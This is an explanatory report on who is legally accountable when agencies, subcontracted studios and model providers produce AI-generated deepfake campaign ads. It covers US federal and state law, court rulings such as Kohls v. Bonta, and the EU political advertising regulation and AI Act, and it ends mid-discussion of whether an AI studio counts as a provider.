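# Accountability for AI-generated campaign content made by agencies and consultancies

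## Who stands between a party and an AI-made campaign message?

Accountability for AI-generated campaign content concerns who must answer for political advertisements that contain *synthetic media*, meaning video, audio or images that AI has generated or substantially altered. Parties have long hired outside firms to write and film their advertising, and some of those firms now use synthetic media. A *deepfake* is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Several people and companies may have been involved by the time a deepfake of a candidate reaches voters, and each can blame another.

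Communications firms have made AI-generated campaign videos since at least 2020. In February of that year, Manoj Tiwari, a politician from India's ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), commissioned a video for the Delhi election in which he seemed to speak Haryanvi. *Political Finance and Patronage Behind Disinformation* (Sharma, 2025) recounts that a firm called The Ideaz Factory built the video from public recordings of Tiwari, and that it went out to more than 5,000 WhatsApp groups. Tiwari chose to appear in his video, but AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm campaign often depicted the sponsor's opponents. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports a Wesleyan Media Project count of 220 AI-generated ads, on which advertisers had spent $137 million by 11 October. In one ad, from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas, an AI-generated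 version of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, defaces a Bible with crayon and recites an invented verse about God's gender.

### A running example

A party pays an agency $50,000 for an online attack on a rival. The agency writes a script of things the rival never said. The party approves the script without asking how the agency will make the clip. The agency pays a freelance studio $8,000 of the money to make it. The studio uses a commercial video model to generate a realistic clip of the rival speaking the lines. Nobody adds a notice that AI made the clip, and the agency posts it online.

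The party is the *sponsor*, meaning the party, candidate, committee or other person who pays for a political ad or on whose behalf others make it. It provides the money, sets the purpose and approves the message. It has read the words and could find out whether the rival ever said them. Its only contract is with the agency.

An *agency* here means any firm or consultant, from a lone strategist to a large advertising house, that a sponsor hires to plan, make or place campaign content. The agency turns a request ("hit them on taxes") into something a voter can watch, and how much of that work the client sees depends on the agency. Trent Wisecup, a creative director at the American firm FP1, describes his methods in *AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (2026). On big campaigns he runs each script through Google's Gemini until it gets a perfect grade, then does the same with Anthropic's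 Claude. On important projects he also tests the script on a simulated panel of voters. He describes the resulting script as ready for the client's approval, while the grading and simulated voters stay within the agency. There is nothing sinister in this, and Wisecup uses the models mainly as critics, but a client who approves only a script learns very little about the tools used to make it.

The *subcontractor* is next, a firm or freelancer that the agency hires and that has no contract with the sponsor. The studio in the example knows exactly how the clip was made, but it may not know whether the words are genuine. WBUR's *Inside the current and future use of AI in political ads* (2025) explained that an AI video released by Senate Republicans in October 2025 showed the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking a sentence that he had really given to a reporter for print. No footage of him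 saying it existed. A studio that has only the script cannot tell a recreated quotation like this from an invented one.

The *model provider* is the company that supplies the AI model or tool. Its contract is with the account holder, here the studio, and includes a *usage policy*, the provider's rules on what customers may do with the model. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can in principle see the request and the output. It has no dealings with the party and may not know that one is involved. A studio can also use open-source software, which comes with a licence but no company monitoring the account.

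The last party is the *publisher*, whoever puts the content before the public: a broadcaster, a social media platform, or the owner of a page. An agency buys space on a platform's terms. The platform receives a finished file and knows little about its origin unless the agency declares it or the file carries *content provenance*, embedded data that record who made and edited the file and with what tools. Publishers can also be small or partisan, and an agency can in effect build its own. Niranjankumar (2024) reported in *How A BJP Hired Consultancy Is Running Troll Accounts Using YouTube Stars* that Varahe Analytics, a consultancy working for the BJP, used young influencers to run a network of proxy pages.

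Each contract binds only the two organisations that sign it. The studio has promised the model provider that it will follow the usage policy, but the agency and the political party have promised the provider nothing. Lawyers usually address this with a *flow-down clause*, which requires a customer to impose the same rules on its own clients, users or subcontractors.

### How common such chains are

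The best-known figure on agencies' use of AI comes from the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC), the US industry's trade body. In an October 2025 press release launching a guide to complying with state deepfake laws, the AAPC (2025) announced that "86% of consultants" have used AI and a third use it daily. The underlying survey, AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025), ran online from 22 April to 4 May 2025 and reached 200 current or lapsed members in the United States, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. Of those surveyed, 86% had used an AI tool for work at least once and 34% used one every day.

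Those numbers show that agencies use AI, but they are weak evidence about deepfakes, because someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy an email counts as a user. Only 12% named generating videos, graphics or ad copy among the most valuable things AI did for them. About 9% used OpenAI's video model Sora, and 6% used the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs. AAPC's follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), surveyed 213 members between 7 and 15 March 2026. Daily use had risen to 57%, but the figure for creative content had moved only from 12% to 16%, well inside the margins of error. The most telling evidence in the follow-up is a comment from a Democratic consultant who had judged that year's Pollies, the industry's awards, and reported entries that used AI to fabricate video of opposing candidates.

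In the 2026 survey, 56% of the consultants said clients or prospective clients had asked about their use of AI in the previous year, and 39% said none had. Even the 56% may overstate how closely clients check the work, since clients often ask about a firm's AI capabilities to decide whether to hire it, not to check a particular clip. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Use Among Political Consultants is Booming. Here's How* (2026) reported that 23% said most of their clients were open to AI but had questions or concerns. Another 13% said most clients did not mind which methods were used as long as they got results.

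Small firms also tend to have a different kind of contract with the model provider. The AAPC found that 76% of firms with up to five people paid for individual subscriptions and 14% for enterprise or custom tools, while 61% of firms with more than 25 people had enterprise or custom tools. A freelance studio is therefore likely to use much the same subscription as any member of the public, under standard terms that nobody negotiated for election work.

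Divyendra Singh Jadoun gives the clearest account of the link between agency and subcontractor. He calls himself The Indian Deepfaker and runs Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, a nine-person studio in the Indian state of Rajasthan. During India's 2024 general election, he told Index on Censorship, in *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024), that parties do not approach him directly: "Their PR agencies and political consultants ask us to make content for them." He had described the same arrangement about six months earlier in Open Magazine's *Living Dangerously with Deepfakes*. WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024) reported that he charged about $1,500 for a digital avatar and $720 for a cloned voice, and took in $55,000 for five campaigns.

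Jadoun's account needs some qualification. Individual politicians do sometimes skip the middleman: WIRED watched two local politicians, one from the BJP and one from the opposition Congress party, come to his studio to have themselves cloned. His account also covers only the work he accepts. He says he turns away many requests, including ones for fake audio of rivals blundering through speeches and for explicit images with opponents' faces added. He says some campaigns also wanted deliberately poor fakes of their own candidate, so that they could dismiss damaging real footage as fake too. Nobody outside the studio can confirm the refusals, and Jadoun has reason to stress them to protect his reputation.

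Later in the same election, Jadoun told Rebelo (2024), of the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, that parties do not go to companies for unethical fakes, because the tools are so cheap that they make the fakes themselves or find someone with fewer scruples. By then he had stopped taking political projects. Some refused orders may also go to political consultancies. Outlook Business' *Deepfake Elections*, from November 2023, draws on anonymous interviews with almost a dozen people at Indian political consultancies. One, who was working on the Telangana state election, admitted to having deployed a deepfake against an opponent the week before, and said no party would complain because all of them did it. On this evidence, the full five-link chain is well documented for flattering or routine content, but an attack clip may come from a shorter chain in which the agency makes the clip itself. The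 tools are commercial in either case. In 2026, Outlook India's *Manufacturing Reality* reported that digital marketing firms working for candidates had used ElevenLabs, ChatGPT and Claude for speeches, campaign videos and personalised messages.

### Four hooks for responsibility

A law that holds someone accountable for an AI-generated campaign message must tie that duty to something the person did or knew. Four grounds recur: paying for the message, making it, publishing it, and knowing about or consenting to it.

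Holding whoever *paid* for an ad responsible is the oldest idea in campaign law and the simplest to defend, because the sponsor wanted the ad, stands to gain from it and can usually afford a fine. The law firm Wiley's overview *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* notes that in most American states with deepfake laws, a depicted candidate can sue whoever paid for or sponsored the ad to have it taken down. The weakness is that a party can hide its role as the buyer. Sharma, who did fieldwork in Indian campaigns between 2017 and 2024, describes how a party asks a corporate donor to sign a contract with the party's chosen vendor for vague "consultancy services". The donor pays through a bank, with proper invoices, and the vendor quietly works for the party, so on paper the party has bought nothing.

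Liability based on *making* the content falls on the person closest to the falsehood. According to Wiley, laws in Montana and Virginia let a candidate sue over an AI imitation much as they would over trademark or copyright infringement. But it is hard to say who the maker is when the agency wrote the lines, the studio typed them in, and the provider's model drew the face. If the maker is the studio, the participant with the smallest fee bears the heaviest duty. Some consultants object to making as a basis for liability. One Republican told the AAPC that AI dramatisations are ethically no different from hiring actors. That is a fair point about a plain re-enactment, but a much weaker one about a clip that viewers believe shows the real rival.

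*Publishing* has the advantage of happening in the open, and stopping the publisher stops the harm. New York's statute, as posted on the State Senate website, places its duty on any person, firm, campaign or committee that "distributes or publishes" a political communication containing materially deceptive media. In the example, those words most obviously fit the agency. Platforms and supporters who forward the clip also distribute it, so lawmakers tend to add a condition about knowledge. New York requires "actual knowledge" that the media are deceptive.

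*Knowing or consenting* therefore seldom stands alone. It narrows one of the other hooks, and its effect depends on what exactly a person has to know. The party in the example knew the script but not that a video model would put the lines in the rival's own mouth. As far as it knew, the agency might have used an actor or a cartoon. If the law requires knowledge of the deepfake, the party's best defence is that it didn't ask, and well-advised parties will avoid asking. If the law requires no knowledge, a sponsor is responsible even for the acts of a rogue contractor, such as the consultant who sent New Hampshire voters robocalls in a cloned Joe Biden voice in 2024. His client said it had not known about the calls. A duty to make reasonable enquiries lies between the two and takes little effort, since the party in the example needed to ask the agency only one question.

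The example was built so that no single participant satisfies all four hooks cleanly, though the agency comes close.

| | Paid | Made | Published | Knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | $50,000 to the agency | Approved the script | Through the agency | The words; not the method |
| Agency | $8,000 to the studio | Wrote the script, ordered the clip | Placed the clip | That the rival never spoke the lines, and that nobody had filmed the rival |
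| Studio | Its own subscription | Generated the clip | No | The method; perhaps not whether the words were real |
| Model provider | No | Supplied the model | No | At most the request and the output |
| Platform | No | No | Carried the clip | Neither, unless someone told it |

### AI labels, imprints and the names behind them

An *AI label* is a notice, placed on the content, that AI made or altered it. An *imprint* is a notice of who is behind a political ad, such as "Paid for by" followed by a committee's name. US law calls an imprint a disclaimer, but Americans use "disclaimer" and "disclosure" loosely for both kinds of notice, which makes them easier to confuse.

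The Schumer video had a small "AI generated" label in the corner. New York requires the label to read "This (image, video, or audio) has been manipulated". Labeling was uneven in 2026. A Front Line Action ad in Michigan showed an invented scene of the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed at a board game and had both written and spoken AI labels, Solender found. The Senate Leadership Fund's deepfakes of Senator Jon Ossoff at a beauty treatment had no label, and Georgia law did not require one.

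Consultants think the label matters a good deal. In the AAPC's 2026 survey, 48% called it ethical to generate realistic audio of a candidate reading the candidate's own printed quotation if the ad discloses it, compared with 14% if it doesn't. But the question concerned a real quotation, and a label helps less with an invented one, because a viewer who learns that AI made a clip of a rival still has to guess whether the rival said the words.

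With an imprint on that clip, viewers would know whom to blame but might still believe that the rival spoke. With only an AI label, they would know to distrust the footage but not who ordered it. Neither notice would identify the agency or the studio. Identifying them requires *vendor disclosure*, any rule that requires a campaign or its contractors to name the suppliers of campaign content to the public or to a regulator. If the party has to list only the firms it paid itself, the record will include the agency's $50,000 but not the studio's $8,000. The studio's payment appears only under *sub-vendor reporting*, which extends the duty to cover suppliers whom an agency paid with the campaign's money.

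## Whom do US laws hold responsible for an AI-made campaign ad?

Who is responsible for an AI-made campaign ad depends mostly on the state. Federal campaign law places its duties on the sponsor and has no rule specifically for AI. Thirty-one states have passed their own rules, which variously apply to the person who paid for a deepfake, made it or distributed it to voters. Federal judges have since blocked some of those state laws on free-speech grounds.

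### Federal law and the sponsor

The Federal Election Campaign Act requires political committees to put a disclaimer, or imprint, on their public communications. The disclaimer must show who paid for the ad and whether a candidate authorised it, but it need not mention AI. Online, the rule covers ads that someone pays to place on another person's website, app or platform. In the running example, if the rival is a candidate for Congress, the clip must carry the party's name when the agency buys advertising space for it. The federal disclaimer rule probably doesn't apply if the agency uploads the clip to an ordinary account and lets supporters share it.

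The Act also bans fraudulent misrepresentation. A candidate, or a candidate's employee or agent, may not pretend to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. For example, a candidate's staff may not send out a fake statement in the name of a rival's campaign. The ban fits the clip in the example poorly because the buyer is a party, and the ban names only candidates and their employees and agents. It also leaves out super PACs, the committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate. A companion clause covers everyone, but only when they impersonate a campaign to raise money. If a candidate had hired the agency, the agency might count as that candidate's agent, but the rival's lawyers would still have to show that making a person appear to speak is the same as claiming to speak for that person.

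In 2023 the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces the Act in civil cases, to make clear that the ban covers deceptive AI ads. In September 2024 the FEC declined to write a separate AI rule and instead issued an interpretation that the ban applies whatever technology a person uses. Candidates therefore cannot escape the ban by blaming the software, but the interpretation did not extend the ban to more people. The Broadcast Law Blog, which covers American media law for radio and television stations, notes that parallel efforts in Congress and at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the broadcasting regulator, produced no national rule either.

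The FEC has been unable to enforce even the existing rules since the spring of 2025, because it needs four commissioners to act and has had two. The FEC (2026) told a court in an April 2026 notice that it had lacked a quorum since 1 May 2025 and so could not authorise its lawyers to defend a lawsuit. Greenwood (2026) reports in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that more than 300 enforcement matters have accumulated, and about a third of them are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The Senate was due to vote on two new Republican commissioners on 7 December 2026. Even with four members, the FEC often deadlocks along party lines.

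The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that campaign finance law stays in force while the FEC lacks a quorum, that the FEC can enforce it once the quorum returns, and that the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases. But a rival who complained about the clip in the autumn of 2026 could not have obtained an FEC ruling before polling day.

### State laws, sorted by the person they reach

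MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with laws on political deepfakes as of July 2026. The Broadcast Law Blog counted 11 about two years earlier. Most of the 31 allow a deepfake that carries an AI label, but MultiState lists four, including Minnesota and Texas, that ban deceptive deepfakes even if they are labeled. Laws with a time limit usually apply during the 90 days before an election. Whom a candidate or prosecutor can pursue depends on which actions a law covers, not on whether it requires a label or imposes a ban.

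Florida and Washington can hold whoever paid for the ad responsible. Florida's 2024 law requires an AI label on a political ad if it uses AI-generated content, made to injure a candidate or deceive voters about a ballot issue, that appears to show a real person doing something that never happened. The criminal penalty for omitting the label falls on whoever is named in the ad's imprint as "paying for, sponsoring, or approving" it. The defendant is therefore easy to find if the sponsor identifies itself honestly. An ad with no imprint breaks a different Florida rule, but prosecutors then lack the notice they need to identify the defendant under this law.

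Under Washington's 2023 law, a candidate whose appearance or speech an ad has altered with synthetic media can ask a court to stop publication and can sue the sponsor for damages. An AI label is a complete defence. The state's campaign finance code provides that if one person pays as the agent of another, "the original source of the payment is the sponsor," so an agency that buys airtime with its client's money does not become the sponsor by doing so.

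Utah's law covers both the people who make an AI-generated campaign ad and those who pay for it. Utah Code's *Disclosure of synthetic media* (2024) defines a "creator" as "a person that uses artificial intelligence to generate synthetic media" and a "sponsor" as "a person that pays for the content". A model provider is not a creator if it "solely provides the technology". A company that only sells access to a video model is therefore exempt, but one whose staff also generate footage for a campaign would presumably be a creator, like any other studio.

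In 2019 Texas made it an offence to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The same person must do both, which fits someone working alone. If a studio creates the video and an agency publishes it, a prosecutor would have to show that they acted together, or that the agency created the video by ordering it.

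A larger group of laws, including the New York statute quoted earlier, targets distribution. California's AB 2839, passed in 2024, applied to any person or committee that knowingly and with malice distributed a deceptive election communication. Under Hawaii's Act 191, no one could "recklessly distribute" materially deceptive media "in reckless disregard of the risk of harming" a candidate's reputation or prospects. Montana's 2025 law combines two approaches, covering anyone who, in the 60 days before voting, sponsors or distributes an election communication that they "knew or should have known" is a deepfake (Ibrahim, 2026, *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*). The "should have known" standard would be the biggest problem for the party in the example, which approved words the rival had never spoken and did not ask how the agency would film them.

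Minnesota and New Mexico criminalise agreeing to distribute deceptive media as well as distributing it. Minnesota's law covers a person who disseminates a deepfake "or enters into a contract or other agreement to disseminate" one. New Mexico's 2024 law makes it a crime to distribute materially deceptive media or to agree with another person to distribute it, and separately requires such ads to be labelled. Someone who hires an agency to run a clip can therefore commit these offences without posting anything, because the hiring is an agreement to disseminate the clip. The studio that made the clip may fall outside these offences if it agreed only to make the file and hand it over, leaving publication to the agency.

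The mental element protects many sponsors in those two states from liability. Minnesota's original law covered anyone who reasonably should have known the item was a deepfake. A 2024 amendment raised the standard, so prosecutors must now prove knowledge or reckless disregard. A party that approved a script and asked no further questions has a fair argument that it was only careless.

| State | Person reached | What the person must know or intend | Sanction |
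|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Whoever the imprint identifies as paying for, sponsoring or approving the ad | Applies if someone made the content with intent to injure a candidate or deceive voters on a ballot issue | Up to a year in jail and a $1,000 fine, besides civil penalties |
| Washington | Sponsor | No knowledge needed | Damages, legal fees, an order against publication |
| Utah | Creator and sponsor | No knowledge needed | Civil penalty of up to $1,000 per violation |
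| Texas | Whoever creates the video and causes its publication | Intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| Minnesota | Whoever disseminates, or contracts to disseminate | Knowledge or reckless disregard, plus intent to injure a candidate or influence the result | Up to 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine; more for repeat offenders |
| New Mexico | Whoever distributes, or agrees with another to distribute | Knowledge that the media are false, plus intent to mislead voters | Misdemeanour; felony for a repeat offence within five years |
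| Hawaii (struck down) | Whoever distributes | Recklessness | Criminal and civil penalties, private lawsuits |

The laws in the table that can send someone to prison require proof of a guilty mind, though Florida's does so only loosely. That proof is hardest to find at the top of a chain of contractors. The laws that don't require it can make the sponsor pay money. This pattern probably owes more to drafting habits than to design. None of the seven laws explicitly mentions agencies.

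### Exemptions for broadcasters and platforms

Federal law forbids broadcasters to censor ads from legally qualified candidates. A station therefore cannot reject a candidate's deepfake for its content, and the Broadcast Law Blog reports that most states with deepfake laws exempt stations that must carry such ads. Other exemptions vary by state. Some states hold a media company liable only if it knew that the ad was a deepfake. Others exempt a company that was paid to run the ad and hold the sponsor who paid responsible. New York grants some or all of its exemptions only to companies that have told advertisers that AI content must comply with state law. Washington holds the medium liable only if it removes the AI label or alters the ad itself. Utah needs no exemption for stations or platforms, since a plaintiff there can sue only the creator or the sponsor.

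These exemptions apply only to the deepfake statutes. The Broadcast Law Blog warns stations that defamation law still applies to ads from anyone other than a candidate, particularly once a complaint has put the station on notice. Stations were sued over edited ads even before the AI boom. Donald Trump sued a station in Rhinelander, Wisconsin, over an ad that spliced one of his speeches to suggest that he had called Covid a hoax. The case was dismissed. Evan McMullin, an independent Senate candidate in Utah, sued stations that kept running an ad edited to make him appear to call all Republicans racist. In the running example the buyer is a party, so a television station that aired the clip would not have the immunity it has for a candidate's own ad. A lawyer's letter to the station may be the rival's quickest remedy.

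Online platforms have much broader protection, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects them from liability for material that other people provide. In 2024, California passed AB 2655, which required large platforms to block deceptive election content. Elon Musk's company X and the video site Rumble challenged the law, and in August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled for them under Section 230, without reaching the free-speech arguments. The Washington Stand, the news outlet of a conservative advocacy group, reports his view that the platforms had no part in the videos the state was concerned about. California has appealed, and the other side filed its answer in March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* case page, which is kept by lawyers for one of the plaintiffs.

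Section 230 does not protect the agency or the studio, because they produced the material themselves. The law's protection of the model provider is less certain, because the customer typed the request but the provider's software generated the footage. A court could treat the provider as a host or as a co-author.

### The example in Utah and in Washington

If the race is in Utah, the law covers the video because the party spent campaign money on it and meant it to change votes. Both the picture and the voice are synthetic, so the words "This content generated by AI" should have appeared throughout. The studio is the creator because it used the model, and the party is a sponsor because it paid. The provider of the video model is exempt.

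The agency's position is less clear. It did not operate the model, so it is not obviously a creator. But it paid the studio $8,000 for the clip, and Utah's definition of a sponsor doesn't depend on whose money is spent, so on a literal reading the agency and the party are both sponsors. The agency would argue that it was only passing on the party's money. Washington's code treats such payments that way, but Utah's text has no similar provision.

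The statute also does not give the party a defence of ignorance. The difficulty for a plaintiff is that the rule on AI labels prescribes the words a communication must display without naming the person who must add them, yet the court may fine a person only for a violation that this person "has committed". The studio can argue that it delivered a file and the agency published it without the label, and the party can argue that it never saw the file. Only a separate duty, to embed content provenance, names the creator or sponsor "who publishes" the ad. The maximum fine is $1,000 per violation, or 2% of what the party paid, and the statute does not define whether ten posts of one clip count as one violation or ten.

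The case would be simpler under Washington's law if the clip appeared in the last 60 days before the vote, when the state's rules on electioneering communications apply. The rival would sue the party and have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the ad used synthetic media, but not that the party knew. The party could not use the defence of having labelled the ad as AI-made, because it had no label. The party would pay damages and perhaps the rival's legal fees, and its contract with the agency would determine whether it could recover that money.

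The agency wrote the false lines, ordered the deepfake and posted it, but it owes the rival no damages under Washington's law, although a court order could still stop it from posting the clip again. The result in Florida would be much the same because the imprint would name the party, but the party would face a criminal charge instead of a lawsuit. Washington's approach is better for a legislator who wants the injured candidate to be able to sue a solvent defendant who cannot plead ignorance. Its weakness is that the people with the most control over the clip bear no direct risk unless sponsors pass it down to them.

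### What the courts have struck down

The most thorough ruling on a deepfake statute is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), also by Judge Mendez, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The plaintiffs were Christopher Kohls, whose parody ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice began the dispute, the satirical website The Babylon Bee, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also makes humorous political posts. They challenged AB 2839, which covered content that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" and was likely to harm a candidate. Mendez held that the law violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

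He first classified AB 2839 as a law that regulated speech based on its topic. It punished deepfakes that could harm a candidate but not those that flattered one, which he treated as viewpoint discrimination. It also set looser rules for candidates, broadcasters and websites than for everyone else. Such a law must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, which requires the state to have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it.

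California argued that AB 2839 punished only a form of defamation or fraud, which the First Amendment does not fully protect. Mendez disagreed, because defamation law compensates people whom a falsehood has harmed, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. The law also let any recipient of the content sue for damages, even if the defendant had only republished it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose protection simply because it is false.

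Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, citing the fake Biden robocalls. But he held that the law failed because California had less restrictive ways to pursue that interest. Candidates could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement. The state could also have limited the right to sue to candidates whom the falsehood had harmed, or confined the law to lies about when and where to vote. The state's expert argued that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for rebuttals to catch up. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowd-sourced corrections such as Community Notes on X, and Mendez found that the state had offered no substantial evidence that such alternatives fail.

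As a fallback, the state asked the court to treat the notice required on satire like an imprint, which courts review less strictly. Mendez refused because he considered satire creative expression and found that the prescribed lettering would often fill the screen. A compulsory notice, he wrote, "would kill the joke". Dropping the rule on letter size would not have saved the law, because satirists would still have had to label their work while serious deception would have needed no label. He also found the law too vague, noting that California's own lawyer would not say whether it covered the Harris video.

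His order protects only the named plaintiffs, and AB 2839 remains law. A campaign agency in California therefore cannot strictly rely on the injunction, though it could make the same arguments with some confidence.

Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, in a case that The Babylon Bee also brought. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on a blog by law professors, reproduces the main part of her reasoning, which is similar to that of Mendez. She found that the statute punished a mere risk of harm, and that the state had not shown that rebuttal, voter education and existing law would be inadequate. Hawaii's lawyers argued that these alternatives would be "less effective", but their expert agreed that better media literacy helps people spot political deepfakes, and objected mainly that it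 costs more than a ban. The lawyers also conceded that much of what the act restricted would already count as defamation. This weakened their case, because it suggested that the act added little except the power to punish speech that defamation law protects.

The plaintiffs in both cases were satirists, but the Montana case of September 2026 suggests that courts may also side with professional campaigners. Accountability in State Government, a political committee, had mailed out doctored images of legislative candidates, including one of a Republican with a pride flag. The state's commissioner of political practices dismissed complaints about the mailers, judging them outlandish enough to count as satire. The committee continued its challenge to the law, and Judge Susan Watters granted a preliminary injunction, which bars the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs while the case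 continues. Ibrahim reports that part of the problem was that the law covered only media made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. Mendez had faulted California's law for the same one-sidedness.

The injunction covers two plaintiffs, the committee and Dan Bartel, a former legislator who coordinates its advertising (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). Bartel, whose position is roughly that of an agency, thus won the same protection as the sponsor.

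Minnesota's law has lasted longer, though it survived its first test without a ruling on the merits. Kohls and a Republican state legislator, Mary Franson, sued in September 2024. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, holding that it did not cover Kohls's openly labelled parodies and that Franson had waited too long to ask for emergency relief. X filed its own challenge in April 2025. In July 2026 MultiState still listed Minnesota among the states with a ban, and listed only California's and Hawaii's laws as blocked. Minnesota's ban requires intent to injure a candidate or influence an election, has no exception for labelled ads, and carries a prison term. It looks vulnerable to challenge under the reasoning of the other three rulings.

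### Would a rule on paid sponsors or agencies fare better?

A narrower law would avoid several of these objections. It could apply only to paid ads, treat flattering and hostile deepfakes alike, require a modest label, and allow only the depicted candidate or a regulator to sue. It would also have a better precedent behind it. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld the federal disclaimer rules under "exacting scrutiny", which requires a substantial relation between the rule and an important public interest. California's AB 2355, also from 2024, is closer to this model. It requires political committees to label ads that AI has generated or substantially altered, and the state's campaign finance regulator enforces it. Neither of the California rulings concerned AB 2355.

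*Kohls* also contains reasons to doubt such optimism. Mendez refused the gentler test partly because of satire, but also because a law compelling non-commercial speech triggers strict scrutiny even if it is purely a transparency measure. For this he relied on rulings of the federal appeals court that covers California, Hawaii and Montana. Singling out paid sponsors or agencies might create another problem, since he also objected to rules that differ by speaker. Campaign finance law routinely makes such distinctions, and the Supreme Court has accepted them where the notice tells voters who is paying. An AI label tells voters how the ad was made, and the Court has not ruled on whether the interest in telling them this carries the same weight.

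Utah's law applies only to paid campaign communications, and it applies whether the content helps or harms anyone, so it avoids the charge of viewpoint discrimination. But it covers an AI-generated sunset behind a candidate's slogan as fully as an invented confession, and a court could find that too broad for a state whose interest is in stopping deception. A rule that covered only realistic depictions of real people, whether friendly or hostile, would answer most of that objection and still cover the clip in the example.

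None of these cases decided whether a law can make an agency disclose its role in a client's ad, but *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) suggests an answer. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past collections had reached the charities. The Court held that this was compelled speech, even though the fundraisers were paid contractors and the information was true. It added that the state could require fundraisers to file the same information and then publish it itself. By analogy, a law that forced an agency to include its name and methods in a client's ad would risk being struck down, while one that made the agency report them to a regulator would be easier to defend.

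## What does EU law require of agencies and their clients?

Two EU laws place duties directly on campaign agencies, unlike American state deepfake laws. *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) requires everyone who earns money from preparing, placing or publishing a political ad to record who is behind it and pass that information on. It covers nearly the whole chain of suppliers but has no rule on AI-made content. The AI Act, also from 2024, requires whoever makes a deepfake with an AI system to disclose that it is artificial. That duty falls on only one party in the chain, and it is open to dispute which one.

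Both laws are regulations, a type of EU law that binds people in all 27 member states without a national statute. Member states still choose the enforcing authority and set the fines, within limits. Most of Regulation 2024/900 has applied since 10 October 2025.

### Sponsors, providers and publishers

Regulation 2024/900 defines political advertising as preparing, placing, promoting, publishing, delivering or disseminating a message, normally for pay. A message from a party, a candidate or someone acting for them counts unless it is purely private or commercial. A message from anyone else counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" a vote or legislation. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity do not count.

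A sponsor is the person "at whose request or on whose behalf" others prepare or publish an ad. In the running example, the agency asked the studio for the clip, so the definition, read literally, makes the agency a sponsor too. Utah's definition raises the same problem. The European Commission's *Guidelines to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025) apply "at whose request" only to people who act on their own account, and treat a marketing agency that orders work for a client as acting on the client's behalf. On this reading, the party is the only sponsor. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulation means.

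A *provider of political advertising services* is anyone who supplies these services as a business, apart from "purely ancillary services". The Commission lists copywriters, design agencies, advertising agencies and political consultancies as examples. The definition covers any type of organisation, so even a charity can be a provider if it sells this kind of work. A *political advertising publisher* is a provider that puts the ad before the public. Publishers have extra duties.

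A party that posts its own ad is not a publisher, because a publisher must be providing a service. The Commission gives the example of a party that hires a contractor to make short videos for a local election, which the party's branches then post on their social media accounts. The regulation covers the contractor even if it only makes the videos, because the party pays it for the work. But under the guidelines, the publisher's duties do not apply to in-house posting. A professional can therefore make a campaign video and keep full records of it, and the video can still reach voters without the label that the regulation requires on a paid placement. Parties now have an extra reason to post ads themselves, since Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political ads in the EU (Euronews, 2025).

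### Is an AI studio a provider?

Under the preamble to Regulation 2024/900, an ancillary service supports political advertising without directly shaping an ad's content or presentation, or directly controlling how others prepare or publish it. Examples include transport, catering, printing, computer services and "graphic, sound or photographic design". A studio that generates video might claim to offer the last of these.

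The Commission wants authorities to decide case by case whether a supplier is ancillary, looking mainly at how much influence it had. Other factors are whether it followed clear instructions from the sponsor, whether it specialises in political work, and whether it knew it was helping to produce a political ad. A photographer hired only to take and edit pictures, with no say in the content, is probably ancillary, as is a print shop that does not control what it prints.

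The studio in the example would point out that it received a finished script and carried it out. A sentence in the final guidelines may help it. Under that sentence, a service is not ancillary if it involves strategic decisions meant to shape the goals, direction or effectiveness of the advertising, as opposed to carrying out tasks on instructions set in advance. The sentence was not in the consultation draft, the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025). It does not make everyone who follows instructions ancillary, though studios will want to read it that way, and the regulation's own test is influence on content or presentation.

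Under that test the studio is very probably a provider. It decided how the rival looks, sounds and pauses, which is a very direct influence on presentation. It is also more like the Commission's video contractor than like the photographer. A freelancer who only removed background noise from the finished clip would have a much stronger case for being ancillary.

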